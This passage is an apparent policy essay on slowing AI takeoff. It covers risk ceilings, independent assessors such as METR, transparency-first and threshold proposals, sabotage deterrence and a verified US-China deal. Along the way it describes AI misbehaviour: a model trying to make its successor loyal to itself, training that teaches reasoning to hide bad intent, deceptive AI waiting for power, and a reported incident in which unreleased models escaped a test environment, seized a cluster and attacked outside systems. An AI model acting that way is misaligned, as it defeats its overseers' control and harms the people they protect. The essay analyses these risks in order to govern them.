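When a new company reached the frontier, a government would therefore have to lower everyone's allowance or accept more total risk. It might also vary the allowance over time. Lifland and colleagues expect less risk early in takeoff than late, so they would set the maximum above the average. If each of the three companies ran a risk of 0.5% a month for the first year, each could run about 1.8% a month for the last six months without exceeding the same total.

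The formula treats the companies' risks as independent. If all three used similar training methods and their models shared a hidden flaw, their risks would overlap, and the total would be less than 40%. In the extreme case where the companies could only fail together, it would be about 16%. An assessor who studied one company at a time could not tell how much the risks overlapped.

Lifland and colleagues call their own ceiling "enormously high" and compare it with a Federal Aviation Administration standard, which allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. Their ceiling of 0.94% a month works out to about 1 in 77,000 per hour, or 13,000 times the aviation limit, and the possible loss is far greater than an airplane.

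The comparison shows that Plan C falls far short of what people demand of other dangerous technologies, not that a government could bring AI risk down to the aviation standard by demanding it. The FAA can end the danger from an unsafe airliner by grounding it, but if the United States stops an unsafe AI company, Chinese companies can keep going. The 0.94% would also be mostly a judgment, because there are no past AI takeovers to study, while engineers can test an aircraft's parts and consult records of past flights.

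### What a ceiling rewards

Suppose a company catches its best model trying to make the next model loyal to the current one instead of to humans. The company should stop using the model until it has fixed the problem. Under a compute-share or model-age rule, the company would lose research time by doing so and get no credit from the regulator. Under a ceiling, the assessors would raise their risk estimate if the company kept using the model and lower it if the company withdrew the model.

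A ceiling also gives companies a reason to choose safer designs that are more expensive or less capable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company can read it for signs of bad intentions. Training a model to produce reasoning that looks good may teach it to hide those signs. A company that avoids such training may end up with a less capable model, but it keeps a way to catch misbehavior. It could also pay for AI monitors or restrict what copies of a model pass to one another. Lifland and colleagues imagine companies agreeing to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, because doing so would reduce each company's assessed risk.

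The assessors would also consider how a company manages risk. A company might give one person the authority to withdraw a dangerous model, and it might have a written plan for what to do if a training run produces a more capable model than expected. The assessors would have to judge whether the company would follow its plan even if that meant falling behind a competitor.

A company could move faster when the evidence of safety was good. Fixed compute shares add most of the extra time early, whereas a well-run ceiling would let companies reach capable but controllable models sooner and spend more time using them for safety research.

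### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Those advantages depend on assessors being able to distinguish a month with a 0.5% risk from one with a 2% risk, and the work so far gives little reason to think they can.

AI companies' own policies mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger precautions, as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). These thresholds are often vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, a phrase too imprecise to enforce consistently.

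Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to find common numerical thresholds for AI companies. To estimate the expected harm that AI misuse adds for each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. They could do this for cyberattacks, but their baseline estimate of worldwide damage without AI was $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose many of the other numbers themselves, as illustrations. They found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons.

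For automated AI research, which could increase the risk of losing control of AI, they propose checking whether a new model breaks the previous trend in AI progress, rather than estimating expected harm. A regulator could use this method to detect acceleration, but not to estimate the monthly chance of takeover.

Some writers doubt that such estimates are possible even in principle. *Dark Speculation* (2025) draws on the economist Frank Knight's idea of uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but can't assign them probabilities. It argues that with frontier AI, people can't even think of all the relevant events. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also predicts that the uncertainty will last, but recommends tracing the steps from a hazard to the harm and estimating how likely each scenario is, which could narrow the uncertainty.

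Experts disagree so widely about AI risk that their opinions give a regulator almost no starting point. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. The choice of assessors and their weights could therefore decide which companies pass. Suppose three assessors estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%. With equal weights, the average is 1.23%, and the company exceeds a 0.94% ceiling. If the highest estimate gets a weight of 20% and the other two get 40% each, the average is 0.88%, and the company passes.

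A period without a takeover would do little to show who was right. If the true risk were 0.94%, there would still be a 60% chance of getting through 54 company-months without one. At 0.1%, the chance would be 95%. A government could learn more by having the assessors also forecast smaller events, such as a model gaining unmonitored access to its company's datacenter. An assessor who predicted those events well might still be wrong about takeover, but one who kept predicting them badly should get less weight.

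Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover, since an AI might gain power in many small steps. Lifland and colleagues suggest early markers, such as a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's own datacenter. Late markers, such as a billion deaths, are easier to recognize but might come long after a government has lost the power to act.

Another dispute would be over the baseline. Many AI companies use marginal risk, the risk a company adds to some existing level. If each company could argue that its rivals would cause a takeover anyway, all three could report a small marginal risk while the total stayed at 75%. The monthly calculation works only if assessors count the risk from each company's own operations, whatever the others are doing.

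A ceiling could still be useful, because assessors who can't distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 1% risk may agree that a company with no working monitors is far over the limit. With today's methods, a ceiling would be better at stopping the most reckless company than at making small changes in how the others behave.

### Who would do the assessing

METR, an evaluation nonprofit, has come closest to doing this job. Anthropic had signed a White House accord promising outside auditors, and in October 2026 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It also said that evaluators should understand how tests can go wrong and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

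METR has already shown that an outsider can find faults in a company's argument. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. It agreed, but only because of evidence that appeared later. It found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate, partly because the company relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a no. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

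METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust. Lifland and colleagues note that the report gives no numerical risk estimates, which a ceiling would require. Any company could also have left the project without the public finding out. METR acknowledged that it needs good working relationships with companies and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also said it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which an assessor enforcing a ceiling would have to make.

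Secrecy remains a problem even with better access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. That is a real concern when Chinese companies can read the report, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check METR's reasoning. Much of the evidence was also ambiguous, so a second assessor with the same access could have reached a different conclusion.

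Pressure from companies could turn assessments into what safety engineers call "paper safety," documents that merely confirm what the company wants to do. Ryan Greenblatt has objected that safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence throughout a system's life. They think AI researchers have too often written arguments for releasing a finished model, whereas aircraft makers rely on both tests and careful engineering decisions from the start. Their version suits a risk ceiling better because the ceiling covers the company's work between releases.

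Developers would still find it hard to write a convincing safety case for the most dangerous models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early argument for the method, acknowledged that nobody knew how to reliably assure the safety of such systems. Models that keep learning after release would make this harder. In AI 2040, the AI Futures Project imagines a breakthrough in such learning and says it would undermine safety cases based on studying a model before deployment.

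Anthropic acknowledges in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. It also worries about "evaluator shopping," in which companies choose the most lenient evaluator. A government could rate evaluators on the rigor of their reasoning and assign the best ones to companies at random, and a common industry fund could pay them. Anthropic would have to follow these rules too, but a large company can afford compliance more easily than a new one. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance.

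Khan suggests the government might do the assessments itself. There are only about five frontier companies to cover, so this could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry. The government would need model access, up-to-date methods and technical staff that it doesn't have.

### Long-term research and stolen models

Even accurate monthly forecasts could leave companies with poor incentives. Research that might make much more powerful AI safe in two years does little to reduce next month's risk, while adding another monitor to today's models might reduce it immediately, so a company trying to stay under the ceiling would add the monitor. Lifland and colleagues admit that their proposal may not encourage enough long-term safety research. Assessors could forecast further ahead, but their estimates would be even less certain. A government could instead require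 a minimum amount of safety research alongside the ceiling.

Theft is another risk that a monthly assessment could miss. A company might have a strong case that it can control a new model, but a rival could steal the model or distill from it and take fewer precautions. If security is weak, keeping companies at lower capability levels for longer may reduce risk more than their own estimates suggest.

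Lifland and colleagues also warn that a badly run ceiling could displace rules that are harder to game. A government that replaced a working compute limit with captured assessors could end up with less protection than before.

### Punishing a company the government dislikes

A risk ceiling is easier to abuse than a compute limit, because officials who wanted to hurt one company could pressure assessors to rate its monthly risk at 1.2% instead of 0.8%. Using the same weights for every company would prevent one kind of favoritism, but officials could still choose assessors whose views they already knew.

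Anthropic's proposed framework has no numerical ceiling, but it offers some protections. An agency might have to go to court before it could punish a company or block a model, and it could act only on specific violations, including an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and companies could appeal quickly. In an emergency, the agency could impose a temporary restriction that would lapse unless a court upheld it. If the agency couldn't rely on its own opinion of the risk, officials with a grudge would have more reason to interfere in the choice of evaluators, though assigning evaluators at random would make that harder.

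Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, argues that governments have caused more of history's horrors than businesses have, and that systems built to control AI could become a tool of repression. He was responding to Plan A, but the worry also applies here. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project replies that the executive branch can already use export controls to stop a company from deploying a model, and the public can't see whether that model was more dangerous than its competitors'. Published assessments could make such unequal treatment easier to spot. But one reader of the reply objected that a government now uses up political capital when it exercises those powers, and that it might lose in court. A law that made restrictions routine could reduce the political capital needed.

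## The case for transparency first and limits only if thresholds are crossed

Nobody can yet measure takeover risk well enough to enforce a limit on it with confidence, and a government that can restrict AI companies might misuse that power. Some people who take AI risk seriously therefore think the government should learn more before it limits anything. It would require companies to disclose more, hire officials who can understand the disclosures, and decide in advance what evidence would justify a limit. A country that followed this advice would enter Plan C only when a limit took effect.

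Advocates of starting with transparency argue first that governments have predicted technology badly. In *Radical Optionality*, the legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026) give the example of a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill that never became law, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, legislators would have needed a new bill to change the definition of a covered model.

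A bad rule can also do harm that is hard to see. Winter and Bullock think that overregulation of nuclear power kept countries burning dirtier fuels, and that the air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. Limits on AI could do similar harm. If a better model would have led to a cure for a disease in 2032 and a limit delays the cure by a year, the limit causes that year's deaths from the disease, though nobody could say who the victims were. Slower AI progress could also slow economic growth, leaving society with less money to prevent pandemics and other disasters.

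### Limits that wait for a threshold

The most detailed plan of this kind is *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published in August 2026 in response to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the letter's claim that companies are getting close to automating AI research. The claims that this would be dangerous, and that pacing is a good response, rest more on qualitative arguments. They still favor preparing, partly because they fear a political backlash. After a serious accident, a government without a plan might adopt a crude measure, such as the ban on new datacenters that some members of Congress have proposed, which would hold back AI for medicine and business as well as AI for AI research.

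Their version of pacing has three steps:

1. The government specifies which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks. Having AI design and train its own successor with little human review might be on the list, while having AI write software for a hospital presumably would not.
2. Careful analysis sets a threshold for those activities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would draft guidelines after hearing from companies and outside evaluators.
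3. If a company crosses the threshold, the government gives it incentives to move computing power and staff elsewhere. They could go to wider use of AI, such as serving customers or building scientific tools like the protein-structure system AlphaFold. They could also go to making further automation safer, by improving the models or by strengthening society's defenses, for instance by using AI to fix flaws in widely used software.

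Fist and Khan suggest in *Should We Pace AI Self Improvement* that thresholds could help opposing camps compromise. Someone who thinks AI will never speed up research much gives up little by accepting a limit that applies only if it does.

Progress under this plan could still be much faster than it is today. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a large jump in AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and Fist and colleagues worry about jumps of that size arriving every week or every day. A limit that allowed one every few months would prevent that scenario and still let AI improve quickly. Lifland and colleagues' 5% cap on research compute is much stricter, since it would immediately cut a company's pace of progress by more than half. But under both plans, the freed chips would go to customers and safety work. The plans differ on when to move the chips and whether to force companies to do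 it.

In the meantime, Fist and colleagues favor measures that would do little harm if the danger turns out to be small. A strict compute cap today would fail this test, because if automated research never took off, the cap would have delayed better models needlessly. Fist and colleagues also want measures to target only serious and irreversible harms, let existing AI keep spreading, avoid handicapping cautious companies and countries, and avoid creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse.

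The plan lists 23 measures, including a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year and CAISI staff stationed inside the companies. It also aims to extend the American lead over China, and one reader objected that this seems to require more of the research the plan is meant to restrain. Most of the measures for extending the lead, such as chip controls and protection against theft, don't require faster research at home. But two of them call for more electricity and more datacenters, which would give companies more compute to automate research.

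The plan also depends on being able to tell dangerous research from other computing. Fist and colleagues think the threat of legal action may already be enough to enforce domestic rules, but that the technology for checking compliance with an international agreement is immature. Without that technology, Fist, Khan and colleagues warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing."

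### Building the power to regulate without using it yet

Winter and Bullock call their strategy radical optionality, which means spending heavily now so that the government has good choices later. They assume that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do. They also assume that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for it will take years.

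The strategy is radical because they would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation. They argue that the stakes justify even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. They would be sparing only with measures that slow innovation.

Companies would first give the government, in confidence, their safety test results and a description of how they protect their models from theft. They would publish whatever would not help competitors. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule of this kind, and the government later dropped it. Winter and Bullock describe the burden as about five companies each sending one email every few months. Outside audits would come next.

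Employees would be another source of information. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, gives special protection to workers who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address those risks. An engineer on another team who noticed a model hiding its work might not qualify. Winter and Bullock want a federal law that protects people who report serious dangers even when no one has broken a law, much as American railroad workers are protected when they report hazardous conditions. This matters more in AI than in most industries because a company can legally do something very dangerous with AI.

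The government would also need people who understand what it receives. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much money as CAISI, and Winter and Bullock think even Britain spends far too little. They suggest a reserve corps of private experts the government could call in during an emergency.

Finally, Winter and Bullock would give agencies flexible legal authority. An agency could update the definition of a frontier model without waiting for Congress, and "if-then" rules could take effect only once a specified event occurred. Critics might reply that officials with these powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock would rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and they point out that hiring experts and collecting reports give officials little power to punish anyone. They leave out broader emergency powers because they think the government was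 already abusing such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract dispute with the Department of War.

### OpenAI's federal blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, would make much of this program legally required but would stop well short of limiting speed.

| Subject | What the law would require | What it would leave out |
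|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Companies test for them, reduce them and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable | A legal maximum |
| New models | CAISI evaluates the most capable ones before public release, once it has the capacity | Power to block a release |
| Compliance | An outside auditor checks each large developer every year | Approval before training begins |
| Incidents | Companies report critical incidents involving deployed models | A clear duty covering models still in testing |
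| Self-improving AI | Outside assessors periodically measure progress toward it | Any limit on that progress |

Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and whistleblowers from retaliation. If CAISI missed its evaluation deadline, a company could release the model without penalty. If CAISI finished on time and recommended changes, the company could still refuse them but would have to publish the findings and its response. OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks.

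OpenAI writes that democratic governments, not any single company, should decide the pace of AI. But its blueprint would only give the government information about that pace, so Congress would have to pass another law to slow it. Anthropic's proposal would go further by letting an agency ask a court to block a model. OpenAI has a commercial interest in controlling its own release decisions, although a new agency with few experts might also make those decisions badly.

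Some people at OpenAI want a slowdown. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes the company's Jakub Pachocki, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until they share common safety standards, but the blueprint would not require them to.

### Whether takeover is too speculative a risk

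Other opponents of binding limits doubt the danger itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a powerful technology that people can control much as they controlled earlier ones. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

Narayanan and Kapoor call takeover risk "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show this. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements settled the question. By contrast, no measurement today could show that the chance of nuclear war is zero. Narayanan and Kapoor think takeover risk is more like the asteroid risk, and that governments should therefore fund research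 to reduce the uncertainty.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to give AI responsibility gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let a similar system run something important. A deceptive AI might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, and better AI should make deception easier to detect.

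This argument works better for customers than for AI companies. A hospital can wait until a model has a long record of good behavior, but the company that makes the model uses it first. Fist and colleagues report that in the July 2026 incident, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and took over one of the company's computing clusters before attacking outside systems. The damage was far from catastrophic, but it began before any customer could have decided whether to trust those models.

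Narayanan and Kapoor also object on moral grounds that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think estimates of takeover risk can't meet that standard because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models to calculate from. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes that it would be wrong to dismiss the prospect of imminent superintelligence, since many well-informed people take it seriously. This shows that reasonable people can hold the belief, but the objection still applies if other reasonable people can reject it. Applied strictly, the standard would rule out restrictions against almost any disputed danger until the harm had happened.

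*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up, describes three features that make an intervention harder to justify: it acts on predicted harm, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses the normal process of government. Plan C clearly acts on predicted harm. Restricting an AI company because a terrorist might misuse its product would burden someone not directly responsible, but in a takeover the company's own system would do the harm. Plan C need not bypass the normal process of government if Congress passes the rules.

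Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience instead, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm. For years, freely available programs have been far better than unaided humans at finding flaws in software. Defenders used them to fix their systems, and security improved, though only after a period in which teenagers brought down major websites. The two now favor helping hospitals, schools and power grids test their defenses with AI, and screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. They warn that if governments restrict AI instead, defenders may lose good tools while determined attackers build their own.

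Advocates of transparency first also doubt that restrictions can gain more than a few months, because rivals catch up so quickly. But stronger defenses, such as more secure hospital networks, would help more against a criminal using a chatbot than against AI that outperformed every defender and already ran its developer's security. The case for Plan C rests mainly on the danger from that kind of AI.

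In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the normal-technology view holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that recursively improves itself. In a note on Anthropic's automation data, Narayanan argues that such a break isn't close. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers, and software has not improved at an explosive rate. Humans will probably keep doing the work that nobody can specify as a task, and Narayanan welcomes this bottleneck because it helps people stay in control. A fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without humans, could remove that control. Narayanan considers such a loop a better target for regulation than training compute, so one of the best-known skeptics has named a threshold that supporters of limits could accept.

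### Whether a limit would arrive in time

Even a well-chosen threshold would be useless if the government acted on it too late. AI 2040 describes an unrestrained race in which research reaches 25 times today's speed in mid-2030 and superintelligence arrives in early 2031. Suppose the threshold is set at that speed and a company crosses it on July 1, 2030. The delays in this table are invented.

| Step | If the government decides after the crossing | If the law already contains the limit |
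|---|---|---|
| Evidence reaches the agency | 3 months | 2 weeks |
| The agency confirms it | 2 months | 2 weeks |
| The government chooses a limit and makes it binding | 6 months | None |
| Companies move their chips | 1 month | 1 month |
| The limit takes effect | July 2031 | September 2030 |

In the first case the limit takes effect after superintelligence arrives, and in the second it takes effect several months before. Faster reporting alone would not fix the slow process, because even if the evidence arrived in two weeks, the limit would not take effect until April 2031. A lower threshold would not be enough either. If the company crossed a five-fold threshold in early 2030, a twelve-month process would end at about the time superintelligence arrived.

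The plan from Fist and colleagues looks more like the slow process. Crossing a threshold would trigger only "consideration" of moving resources, and they don't ask the government or the companies to commit to any particular guidelines in advance. They think the guidelines would be useful mainly for making officials and companies plan for the "day after" explosive growth. In a one-year takeoff, it may be too late to start debating what to do once a threshold has been crossed.

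Getting the evidence would be hard too. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that acceleration could come with little warning and that much of the crucial information stays inside the companies. They would protect whistleblowers and require companies to disclose their risk management, incidents and the rules they train their models to follow. But they would let companies choose whether to publish most figures on how far they have automated research and how fast their models are improving. A company near the threshold would have a reason to publish less. Winter and Bullock's confidential reports could fill part of this gap if the law made them frequent and specific enough. OpenAI's yearly audits might happen only once during the takeoff.

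Officials might also disagree about what the evidence means. In August 2026, Anthropic's tests suggested that its models had begun improving faster, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up. OpenAI concedes that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress toward self-improving AI.

Supporters of waiting could reply that takeoff will probably be slower than this. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss the idea that AI must encounter failures in the real world before it can learn from them, and that people may not want to be the test subjects. This is a good reason to expect slow progress in self-driving cars, but a weaker one for AI research, where many experiments run on a company's own computers. Even *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay skeptical of sudden takeoffs, distinguishes how fast models improve from how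 fast the economy changes. A government that waited for signs in the economy could miss a takeoff inside a datacenter.

A better reply is that Congress could pass the limit now and have it take effect only if a company crosses the threshold. Winter and Bullock's if-then rules would allow this. They would also avoid some of the dangers of emergency powers, because Congress would choose the limit in advance and an agency would decide only whether a company had crossed the threshold. An agency under political pressure might still refuse to find that one had. Congress could instead make the limit apply automatically on a set date unless a company showed that it was below the threshold. That would be faster and harder to ignore, but companies would be subject to the limit whenever the evidence was unclear, which supporters of waiting want to avoid.

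The nine-month rule on research models has a similar effect without a trigger. The faster AI progresses, the more the rule burdens companies, and nobody has to certify that takeoff has begun. It therefore comes close to meeting Fist and colleagues' test that a policy should impose little burden if the danger proves small, although it would be binding from the first day.

Winter and Bullock's point about preparation also applies to the limits. A government that waits for the threshold would be trying to enforce its first limit in the middle of takeoff.

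## The case for going beyond domestic rules, by sabotage or by treaty

A domestic law binds only domestic companies, however early it takes effect, so Chinese companies can keep developing AI at full speed. Some people conclude that the United States should hold China back through sabotage or threats. Others conclude that the two governments have to slow down or stop together.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

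Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang made the best-known case for coercion in March 2025. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that built superintelligence first might overpower all the others, and a country that lost control of it might ruin them, so its rivals have a reason to stop the attempt either way. The rivals could probably do so, because frontier AI projects depend on expensive sites that are easier to damage than to protect. A government that expects its rivals to sabotage it has little to gain from a bid for dominance.

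Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and they advise governments to prepare for it deliberately. One can accept their prediction without accepting their advice.

MAIM would appeal to someone who fears takeover because it would slow both countries without requiring a treaty or trust. If the threat worked, nobody would have to carry it out. Plan C slows only one country, and only while that country keeps its lead.

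It is doubtful that the threat would keep working. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that countries would have to be able to see and interfere with each other's projects. Security would have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but poor enough to let a foreign government look in. Frontier training is hard to hide now because it takes many thousands of advanced chips, but Barnett and Scher warn that this could change. Supporters of Plan C also want much better security at AI companies, which would reduce the visibility that MAIM needs.

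Governments would also need to roughly agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. AI improves in many small steps, and no single step looks worth a war. A government that acts early may attack a harmless project, but if takeoff is as fast as AI 2040 imagines, waiting for proof may leave it only months to act.

Even a successful attack would only delay a determined rival. The rival could replace the chips it lost, give the remaining ones to its best company, and get more out of them as algorithms improved. To stop the rival's AI project permanently, the attacker would have to strike repeatedly, and each strike could start a war.

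### Sabotage to buy time

AI 2040's Plan B includes sabotage as well as threats. If sabotage set China back by a year, a six-month American lead would grow to eighteen months, and the United States could spend the extra time on safety. Lifland estimates that takeoff would last 0.5 to 1.5 years longer under Plan B than under domestic regulation.

In AI 2040's scenario, as Hamamoto summarizes it, the president offers frontier AI to countries that join an American-led coalition and announces that the others "will become our adversaries." Other countries ask how they can check that the Americans are following the rules themselves, and get no satisfying answer. The two sides move from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president must choose between handing control to AI systems and escalating toward war. Each country escalates because it fears that the other will reach superintelligence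 first, and AI 2040 casts neither as the villain.

Marsh thinks sabotage would give the United States much less time than a deal would, and could plausibly cause a third world war. It would also make a later deal harder, because after years of chip production in a hostile atmosphere, each side would struggle to verify what the other had, and more would be at stake.

That matters because the time gained by sabotage eventually runs out. Marsh lists four ways such a race could end. The United States could build a decisive advantage and impose its will on the world, or it could hand control early to superhuman AIs that might be misaligned. China could escalate, at the risk of a world war. Or the two countries could make a deal, which looks like the least dangerous ending and is the one whose chances sabotage hurts most.

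Plan B would also concentrate power. Marsh expects leaders to claim that they must keep the best models to themselves for strategic reasons, and that openness would slow the country down. In the scenario's version of Plan B, a single president already controls the merged national project.

A government might also carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown. Sabotage is easier politically, because damaging a rival looks like a victory, while using the lead for safety means telling powerful companies to wait. If sabotage extended the American lead from 6 months to 18 but the government let research continue at full speed, safety researchers would get no extra time, and the United States would have attacked a nuclear power. AI 2040 argues that politicians could easily distort Plan B in this way, and that the result would add concentrated power and early escalation to all the dangers of the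 present race. A government that lost its resolve under Plan C would also go back to racing, but it would not have attacked a rival.

These objections are weaker in an emergency. If a foreign company were weeks from finishing a system it plainly couldn't control, and its government refused to step in, the risk of war might be worth taking. Plan C offers little in that situation beyond urgent negotiation. Ruling out sabotage is easier to defend in the years before, when the danger is less certain and an attack could destroy the chance of a deal.

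### Renouncing sabotage does not prevent it

An American government that follows Plan C leaves Chinese projects alone, but China may not leave American ones alone. In AI 2040's story about a deal, Beijing worries about what the United States might do to it after reaching superintelligence first. In the story about an unrestrained race, Russia, India, Europe and Brazil come to fear domination too. Hamamoto also mentions a footnote predicting that militaries will prepare offensive options under any plan, even one with a treaty. Marsh thought China was only a little less likely to escalate to war if American companies raced without oversight than if the US government joined the race and sabotaged its rivals, and the risk might be no lower at all.

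Marsh was writing about unregulated companies, and good rules could make China less afraid. If the United States published audited figures showing that its companies used only 10% of their compute for capability research, Chinese officials would have some evidence that nobody was racing for dominance. But a Plan C government also intends to stay ahead, and will probably tell voters so. Even a slow American company with a small lead would reach superintelligence first. China would therefore have the strongest motive to attack late in takeoff, when the United States would most want more time.

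Security that keeps out thieves also keeps out saboteurs, so it is the natural defense under Plan C. But it hides a project from rival governments, which may then assume the worst. Published accounts of compute use, perhaps confirmed by foreign observers, could reassure them somewhat without exposing the models.

The US government could also promise never to strike first while threatening to retaliate for an attack on its own projects. The threat might protect American datacenters, but it would not slow Chinese research. China would also have trouble verifying the promise, because a country that can retaliate can usually also strike first.

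### A verified slowdown with China

Lifland and colleagues estimate that domestic limits could gain at most a year or so of extra time unless China also regulates reasonably. An international agreement could gain years, and potentially decades. A domestic regulator also doesn't control the companies that are behind, so it can't know how low a risk level it can realistically demand.

Scott Alexander, who contributed to AI 2040, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why China might agree. Like the Americans, its leaders worry that AI is moving too fast, that it is disrupting society, and that nobody can rule out a catastrophe. They are also losing the race, so an enforced tie would benefit them.

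To check on each other, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design AI chips and few factories make them. They would also locate the existing chips. Most are in datacenters that use entire power plants' worth of electricity, and sales records would lead to many of the rest. All the chips would then go to licensed datacenters that the other side could inspect. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take a year or two to get ready.

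In the scenario, as Hamamoto reports it, companies that bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $100 million, declare their holdings first. Within a year, the two governments have accounted for the chips of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute. They can't trace about 1% of sales, mostly because of old chips and smugglers who kept no records of their customers. Analysts later find half of these untraced chips by spotting datacenters in satellite images, and the governments offer cash and amnesty for the rest. Alexander's less optimistic figure is that 1.5% of chips stay hidden. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country would need more than a decade to turn that much compute into a decisive advantage.

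The deal might not last that long. Scott Alexander gives two precedents from arms control on Astral Codex Ten. The START treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades but were suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. He therefore wants both parties to the deal to get what they need from it within a decade or two.

If the deal broke down, the world could be in more danger than before it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that the deal would pause software progress while chips kept accumulating. Total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By Greenblatt's formula for software progress, 100 times the compute would make progress about eight times as fast, even with no extra research labor. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would take about six and a half weeks.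 The extra chips could also run more AI researchers, which would shorten the takeoff further.

AI 2040 proposes to prevent this through what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would build its new datacenters where its rival's military could easily reach them, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, both would lose those chips. The treaty plan thus includes its own form of deterrence, but one that both governments would have agreed to beforehand. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that such vulnerability may tempt a government to strike first, or to destroy the chips during a false alarm. Friedman also complains that AI 2040 treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of countries with their own interests.

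*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, raises a more practical objection. The plan describes in detail how national regulators would bind companies, but it has no procedure for settling a dispute between the two governments over what those regulators should forbid. Countries that could cripple each other's economies would want to know the procedure before they signed.

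### A halt

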